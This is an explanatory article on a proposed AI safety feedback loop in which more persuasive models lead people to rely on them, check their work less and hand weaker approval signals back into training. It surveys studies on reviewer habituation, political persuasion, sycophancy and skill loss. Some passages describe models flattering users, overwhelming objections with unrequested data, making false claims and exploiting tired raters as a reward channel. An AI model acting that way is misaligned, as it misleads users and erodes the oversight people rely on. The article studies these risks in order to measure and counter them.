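# Feedback loops between AI capability, human reliance and weakened oversight

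## What is the feedback loop between AI capability, reliance and oversight?

In AI safety, the feedback loop between capability, reliance and oversight is a proposed way that AI systems could drift away from what people want without anyone intending it. As models improve, they become more convincing, and people give them more work and check it less carefully. Developers then train or release the next model based on that weaker checking, and the next model is more convincing still. Parts of the idea are more than forty years old, but the full loop, including the training step that closes it, is recent. Most of the evidence concerns individual steps.

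A programmer might start using a coding agent, a program built on a language model that plans, writes and runs code with little direction. At first the programmer reads every change the agent proposes and sends quite a few back. Most of the changes turn out fine, and by the third month the programmer only skims the agent's summary and checks that the tests pass before approving. One approved change removes a check on what strangers can type into a web form, but nothing breaks that day. The company behind the agent logs the approval as a success, with no record of whether the programmer spent ten minutes reading the change or two seconds. It then trains the next version to produce more of the kind of changes that programmers approve.

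Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a drift like the hypothetical programmer's in real projects. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on the code-hosting site GitHub between January and July 2025, covering 11,429 reviews. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Ordering the reviews by the reviewer's experience shows a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%, and a 22% fall in comments on particular lines of code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months. These results don't prove that reviewers became careless, because the agents received updates during the period and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code improved. If it did, approving more of it and commenting less was sensible.

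A test by the AI company Anthropic separates right approvals from wrong ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent that kept asking for permission to run commands. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they came early in a session and about 5% when they came after 50 or more requests. The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a human checker accepts as right, therefore rose from about 83% to about 95%. Better code cannot explain the drop in blocking, because the planted commands were all dangerous. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check.

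### The four links

The programmer's story breaks into four links:

1. Better models convince people more.
2. People rely more on models that convince them.
3. Reliance weakens checking.
4. Weak checking shapes the next model, or lets the present one's faults stand.

A model's persuasiveness is how far its output moves a person's belief or decision, whether or not the output is true. One source of persuasiveness is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that sycophancy also suppresses the signal that would otherwise lead a user to correct the system.

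Reliance means acting on a model's output or leaving a task to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer with a deadline, for example, may rely on code without trusting it much. Overreliance is accepting wrong output when the person could have checked it or done the task better alone, such as accepting code with a security hole that the programmer knew enough to spot. Oversight is anything people do to monitor, check, correct or stop what an AI system does.

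The feared result is misalignment, in which an AI system's behaviour departs systematically from what its developers, its users or the public intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term just as broadly. The breadth is useful here because a code change can please a hurried programmer and score well on the developer's measures, yet be one that neither the programmer nor the developer would want after examining it properly.

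Lax checking could affect a model that is trained on human judgements. The usual way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Since people can't rate every output, developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores in training. If the raters favour fluent mistakes, a reward model that predicts their ratings well will score those mistakes highly too. Some developers train on their users' clicks instead of hired raters' judgements. Ratings, comparisons and clicks are all approval signals when developers use them to evaluate or train a model.

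Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of one such scheme, for the autocomplete in the code editor Cursor. The model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

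so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. It enters only through the programmer. Suppose a programmer accepts 10% of wrong suggestions: a wrong suggestion then earns −0.15 on average, and training discourages it. Let that false approval rate creep up to 40% and the same wrong suggestion earns +0.15, so training encourages it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but any reward built on acceptance alone has a tipping point of this sort somewhere.

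Faults can also persist without any training. An error that nobody notices stays in the software and leaves the agent's record looking clean, which gives the programmer one more reason not to check. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a small loop of this kind between one user and one system, in which the user may come to correct less, verify less and tolerate more errors. The paper is a framework rather than an experiment, but it illustrates how part of the feedback loop can operate without any change to the model.

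### From control rooms to coding agents

Reliance on automation weakened human checking long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and flight decks where designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. Skills decay without practice, so an operator who has watched a machine for years may take over as a novice, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even a motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, and Bainbridge adds that operators do not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" for the operator to judge whether the computer is deciding well, because the computer was installed to make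 better decisions than the operator can.

Bainbridge's argument does not describe a complete feedback loop, though, because it has no step in which an operator's inattention trains the machine. How far the rest of the argument applies to AI is also unsettled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls its application to software agents "analogical rather than measured". That caution applies to the decay of skill, since the two studies above measured how people checked and not what they could still do.

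In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure quickly from goals that are not. People can use trial and error to learn what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot in the same way help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue each kind of goal. Institutions that use it end up pursuing stand-ins, such as a reported sense of security instead of actual security. In his account, people notice the failures and repair the measures for a while, but eventually the repairs become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people hand those over to trial and error as well.

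Bainbridge and Christiano give different accounts of how human oversight fails. Bainbridge describes an operator whose skills decay, whereas in Christiano's account human judgement can stay as good as it ever was and still become inadequate, because the systems it has to judge keep improving. Regular practice would help with skill decay but do little to help people keep up with the systems. Christiano also describes a broader problem, a whole society guided by bad measures, which is close to what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

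*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) describes a feedback loop between user oversight and agent training. It begins with a user who must both get work done with an agent and supervise it. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and asks for permission so often that the user stops paying close attention. A tired user may accept a fluently explained plan that an alert user might question and refuse to approve. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents by completed tasks, user disapproval and other traces of behaviour. If they treat the tired user's approvals as success, training begins to favour the confident summaries, fewer interruptions and easily skimmed plans that win such approvals. These give the next user less reason to stop and think, and the loop repeats.

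This can happen without any developer wanting it. It only requires that approval diverge from correct and well-examined action, which is harder for developers to count than approval is. Mitchell and colleagues write that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel."

Mitchell and colleagues rightly label their diagram of the loop "potential". Their position paper cites evidence for several of the steps, for example that users prefer and trust sycophantic models, but no experiment that tracks a change through the whole loop. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. That is a fair reason to expect slower adaptation, but not to expect none. They also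 note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a sign that human feedback will not reliably correct models. But a model that does not learn from human approval also cannot learn from it to exploit tired approvers, unless the AI judges learned their standards from the same approvals. In proposing remedies that range from enforced breaks to planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues also assume that the loop can be broken at more than one point.

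### Loop gain

How much a loop like this matters depends on its gain, g, the share of a small disturbance that returns after one full trip. Suppose reviewers become slightly laxer, so that one extra faulty change in every thousand gets through. The next model, trained on those approvals, is a little easier to wave through, and this adds a further g faulty changes. Those return as g², and so on. The total is

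1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g between 0 and 1.

At g = 0.5 the original disturbance settles at 2. At g = 0.9 it settles at 10. At g = 1 every trip adds as much as the one before and the total has no limit, while above 1 each trip adds more than the last, until something outside the formula intervenes. (Something always does in the end, if only because nobody can approve more than 100% of changes.)

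A feedback loop can therefore amplify changes without running away. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes recommender systems as closed loops in which outputs shape people's behavior, that behavior becomes training data, and small differences grow. Any positive gain produces some growth of this kind, but runaway growth requires a gain of at least 1.

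The gain g of a chain of links is the product of their separate strengths. Even if each of the four links passed on 80% of a disturbance, g would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, and a disturbance of 1 would level off at about 1.7. Showing that every link exists therefore does not show that the loop grows without limit. Estimating g also requires measurements that can be combined, and they seldom can be. One experiment measures a shift in opinion, another a change in approval rates, and no one knows how to convert between them.

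Some user behavior also works against this loop. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are still paying some attention. Experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, against about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, at around 9% of steps instead of 5%, according to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They may be replacing some approvals with checks while the agent works.

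Developers can also weaken the loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a Cursor coding model that trains on user responses and is updated as often as every five hours. The model drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The engineers noticed the change in how often it made edits and rewrote the reward. They argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That holds for faults users notice, but not for ones they overlook, such as a missing check on a web form.

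### Two versions, and what would establish them

In the loop described so far, the developer learns from what customers approve, and customers receive the result. Another version runs inside AI companies, where AI agents write the code, prepare the training data and review one another's work, so a fault can reach the next model without going through customers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calls this a "misalignment cycle" and labels its diagram of the cycle "illustrative". Christiano had already acknowledged that the same basic problems would occur within a single lab if progress were fast enough. Persuasion matters less in this version, since staff may stop checking simply because there is too much to check.

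To test the version of the loop that runs through users, researchers would first have to measure the same people's false approval rates over months, using known errors. A rising overall approval rate isn't enough, because the model's work may have improved. They would also have to show that a developer trains on those approvals and how much weight the approvals get. The most direct experiment would train one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired reviewers, then have a fresh group review the output of both. If this group approved a larger share of the errors from the copy trained on tired reviewers' approvals, the experiment would have shown one full pass through the loop. Dividing the difference between the fresh group's false approval rates for the two copies by the difference between the tired and rested reviewers' rates would give a rough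 first estimate of g.

Establishing that the loop is running inside companies requires different records: how much of the agents' work people review, how many errors turn up in random samples of the rest, and, most importantly, a traced case in which a fault in one model's work entered the training or testing of its successor and made the successor's faults harder to find. Without such a case, heavy automation and little review show only that a company is exposed to the loop. Nearly all of these records belong to the companies.

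## Are more capable models more persuasive, and less accurate when they persuade?

The first link in the loop is that more capable models are more persuasive. Most experiments on this concern politics, because a researcher can tell a model which side to argue and then measure how far people's views move. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points, measured as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. A month after talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI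 model, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

### Size or training

Developers can build more capable models by using more computing power to make them larger, or by improving post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds to people. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same post-training to open models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate fell to 0.32 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which includes both zero and the effect found in the open models. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives the result as about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase. That figure is an average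 over all the models, and it is less certain for the commercial products that most people use.

Post-training made a bigger difference than model size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although outside estimates put the two at the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are probably much larger. On the average trend, a developer would need roughly a hundred times as much computing power to gain those 3.2 points from size alone.

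Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This increased the opinion shift by 2.3 points for open models, but only 0.6 for commercial ones. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. As with RLHF, the score depended on how people responded and did not measure whether the replies were true.

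Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

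### More claims, and more false ones

A language model with web search checked 466,769 of those claims and rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The share of accurate claims was lower when models relied on facts to persuade. When the March GPT-4o was told to supply evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. That version's claims were also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than those of its less persuasive predecessor. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

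Among models given the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy came with the instructions and post-training that led models to make more claims, not with capability as such. But when the researchers trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and persuasion did not measurably change.

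The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. When they held the total number of claims constant, a larger share of false ones had no detectable effect on persuasion either. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce 25 claims in a short chat runs out of solid ones. If so, a developer who rewards persuasion can get false claims even without rewarding them.

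The number of false claims grows faster than the error rate because the number of claims grows too. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, and anyone trying to catch them would have to check about four times as many claims.

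### Against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had good reason to be persuasive, including debaters. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether a human or a model was writing to them. The debaters chose the policy issues they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinion, in points relative to a non-political chat, and AI's lead over that group.

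| Human persuaders | Selection | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. They wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

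When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Per word, the AI argued no better than a well-prepared human. Filling 300 words with relevant material takes some competence, but much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. The restriction changed length, delay and number of claims together, so it cannot by itself isolate the effect of the claims. Other evidence suggests that the claims mattered, because their number predicted persuasion better than the number of words did and accounted for 89% of the variation across human and AI conditions. The number of accurate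 claims was a weaker predictor than the total number.

A conversation of about 14 minutes with 37 claims gives a reader about 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read and reply. Participants were poor judges of what they had read. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. But nobody had asked participants to check anything, and a reviewer whose job is to find errors might do better.

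The AI also raised more money than human fundraisers did. In the fourth experiment, participants talked either with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effects on opinions also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

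### Differences between leading models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives reason to doubt that general capability drives persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models, on raising the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The uncertainty around these averages is large, but the order was the same on both issues. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four, although when it launched that July it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

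Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is a comparison with campaign advertisements. An earlier experiment found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, whereas the newer models moved support for a tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. But the video lasted at most a minute and the chats had a median of seven turns, so some of the gap may come from the extra time. The two rounds of their own experiments also don't show a clear rise between generations. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect went from 15.9 to 16.7 points and Gemini's from 14.1 to 13.6 with newer models, while the effect of Grok 4, which was used in both rounds, went from 12.7 to 10.7. The August chatbots argued only against the increase, while the November ones argued both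 sides, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

They also found that the instruction to supply facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When GPT-5 chose its own approach, it often urged people to do something, such as call a representative or sign a petition. Conversations with more of this tended to produce larger shifts, while those that relied more on explicit sources and numbers did not. These are correlations based on another model's ratings, which measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims were made. They still suggest that models can persuade by means other than supplying more claims.

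### Outside the survey

All of these studies paid people to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. First, 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose assistant built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some used a version instructed to argue quietly against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally. Others kept the ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

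Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no measure of support, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point change is statistically indistinguishable from zero (interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a finer scale, covert persuasion had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

One obstacle was a lack of opportunity. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. But the effect was also small among people whom the assistant did reach with its assigned argument, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People with more openings for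 the topic received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but their views shifted no further. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one.

The open chatbot also changed participants' opinions, even though they readily recognised that it was trying to persuade them, so persuasion did not depend on secrecy. Users of the covert version rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues gave the covert version deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might make a chatbot more persuasive. They also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and would expect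 smaller shifts on a polarised one. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that six-minute chats moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris and Harris supporters a little over two points towards Donald Trump, although similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger shifts.

### Persuading someone who is checking

Code either has a security hole or does not, and a programmer reviewing an agent's code can run tests. People debating a policy such as the minimum wage often lack that protection. However, the covert chatbot was limited by how few openings it had to bring up its subject, and this limit disappears when a person asks a model for an answer, because the person has already raised the subject. The persuasive effect also doesn't have to last, because an approval takes seconds and stands even if the reviewer's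 confidence has faded a month later.

The political experiments also leave out the most relevant moment, when the person says the answer looks wrong. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied such moments at Boston Consulting Group in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics in its favour. When they pressed harder, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. When challenged further, it used a broader mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts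 of data and analysis nobody had requested, enough to overwhelm a user's own judgement. The models in the political experiments also made many claims, but here no one had told the model to persuade.

The study logged what GPT-4 wrote, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the rhetoric worked. To show an effect on oversight, researchers would need to know how many consultants dropped a sound objection, and how many would have dropped it after a short, neutral reply. Walsh quotes Randazzo as describing users who are persuaded or "beaten down" into accepting the output, but does not say how often this happened. Walsh gives the sample as 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives it as 244. The 72 may be only those who challenged the model, in which case the study describes unusually sceptical users.

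Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and learning, objects that the researchers tested a model from 2023 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer. A student might reasonably defend the same recommendation against a professor. This is a serious problem for the study, because users should want a model to defend its answer when it is right, and a case about which brand to back does not clearly show whether the model was right.

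Models can also abandon a right answer when challenged. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) studies sycophancy when a user rebuts a model's answer, and starts from the observation that models pick the better of two answers more reliably when they see both side by side. If a model sometimes defends a wrong answer and sometimes abandons a right one, a checker can learn little about who is correct from how the model reacts to a challenge. A direct test would give checkers wrong answers to questions with known solutions, let the model defend those answers at full length to some checkers and in 50 words to others, and count how many in each group withdrew a valid objection.

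## Does using AI increase reliance on it and weaken the skill to check it?

In the next steps of the loop, people rely more on models that convince them, and this reliance weakens their checking. They may check less well because they put in less effort, as Anthropic's testers may have done after 50 permission requests, or because they have lost the skill needed to check well. A break or a bonus may restore effort quickly, but a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Few studies follow people from use to reliance to lost skill. Most measure how people feel about a model, whether they accept its wrong answers, or how well they work without it.

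### Wanting to come back

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want to return to a model that takes their side. In its most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked with the sycophantic model trusted it about 0.4 points more than the other group trusted theirs, and rated themselves 0.6 points more likely to bring it a similar question. They were also about a point more certain that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to make peace.

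These ratings record what people intended after a single conversation, not the dependence mentioned in the paper's title. Nobody checked whether people went back. The experiment also had no neutral model, so part of the gap could come from people disliking the model that criticised them. Cheng and colleagues note that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to set up.

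In another experiment, they gave 801 people a written reply about an imagined quarrel, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. People trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when the label said AI, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. A user who says they distrust AI may therefore be no harder to sway.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or used no assigned AI. They generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among users of the sycophantic model than among users of the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted,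 which supports the feedback loop less strongly than a growing difference would. Of the reactions participants rated after each conversation, only the sense that the AI understood them rose over the three weeks.

This too was an inclination rather than observed behaviour, because the researchers had fixed the number of conversations and could not see whether people would have sought out more. Participants spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of model without labels and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic model received 54.6% of the choices. That is closer to behaviour, but the finding concerns personal advice and may not apply to code review, where users have some interest in hearing about mistakes.

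### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how people responded when an AI gave them a wrong answer. Participants worked through seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. (A classic puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.) In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

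People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and adopted 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

The 79.8% false approval rate exaggerates how far the AI misled people, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer on their own, and they probably consulted the AI most on the puzzles they found hardest. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because who had the AI and when it was wrong were both random. When the AI was wrong, people gave about 30% fewer correct answers than they would have alone, which is overreliance in the strict sense.

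Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI were not detectably less confident.

In one further experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered scores overall but made no clear difference to how often people who asked the AI for advice followed it when it was wrong (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit). In another, people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% without the payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Even with both, participants solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% without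 AI.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments are more useful here than ratings of trust because they measure behaviour. But each experiment lasted a single sitting, so the results show that people overrely on AI, not whether using it increases their overreliance. People who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong advice, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after doing the puzzles, which could have changed their answers.

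### Does reliance grow with use?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how reliance changes over a series of conversations. Students first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

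In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer, as did 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers had picked a question each student was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Later experiments removed the feedback, and students could no longer tell good advisers from bad. Jones and colleagues report that, overall, acceptance with feedback was 67% for helpful models and 21% for unhelpful ones. Without feedback, it was 38% for helpful models and 48% for unhelpful ones, and the paper treats the two as equally persuasive.

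Across the experiments, reliance was high from the start, and the main change was a fall when people learned that the adviser was wrong. A reliable adviser did become more persuasive in the first experiment, from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth, but the results as a whole do not fit a simple account in which use increases reliance. The feedback loop may not need reliance to rise. If people accept most of a model's claims from the beginning and never find out which were false, their checking will remain weak throughout.

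In data covering months of ordinary work, Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals about twice as often as new users. The comparison was between users with 750 or more sessions and users with fewer than 50, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. This measures behaviour, but experience may not have caused the difference, because nobody assigned users to gain it. Those who reached 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to let it run without approvals from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic acknowledges, in a text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to suit preferences for more independence.

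The longest 0.1% of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' changing habits probably account for some of it.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they do so especially in complex tasks. They may have learned where to look for faults, but testing that would require counting the faults they catch. Yu and colleagues' GitHub study is better evidence of a change within the same people, though it doesn't count those faults either.

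### Learning less in the first place

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand students in all, to practise maths with plain GPT-4, with a version set up as a tutor, or with only their notes and textbooks. There were four 90-minute sessions, and after practising, the students took an exam without help. Students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those with no AI during practice, but 17% lower on the exam.

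The tutor version gave hints instead of answers. Its users scored 127% higher than the no-AI group during practice but did about as well as that group on the exam, so the tutor prevented the loss but produced no detectable gain. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), which fits equations for skill loss to this and other studies, takes the result as a sign that partial practice protects skill. That is plausible, but the tutor's help was also more accurate, because the researchers had given it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

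Students who had used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less. They had solved more problems with it, and they had no evidence before the exam that they were learning less. People who don't notice that they are learning less have no reason to change how they use the tool.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library, half with an AI assistant and half without. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assisted group finished the task slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be why they learned more. Within the assisted group, those who mainly asked for explanations did better on the quiz than those who had the assistant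 write the code. But they chose to work that way, so they may simply have been keener to learn.

The people in both experiments were learning something new, so the results show that AI can stop a skill from forming, not that it can destroy a skill somebody already has. Mitchell and colleagues make the same distinction, and warn that some users may never acquire the expertise they would need to supervise an agent. This matters most for the next generation of reviewers. A senior programmer who learned before coding agents existed could remain a good reviewer for years, while the junior programmers due to take over may never become good reviewers.

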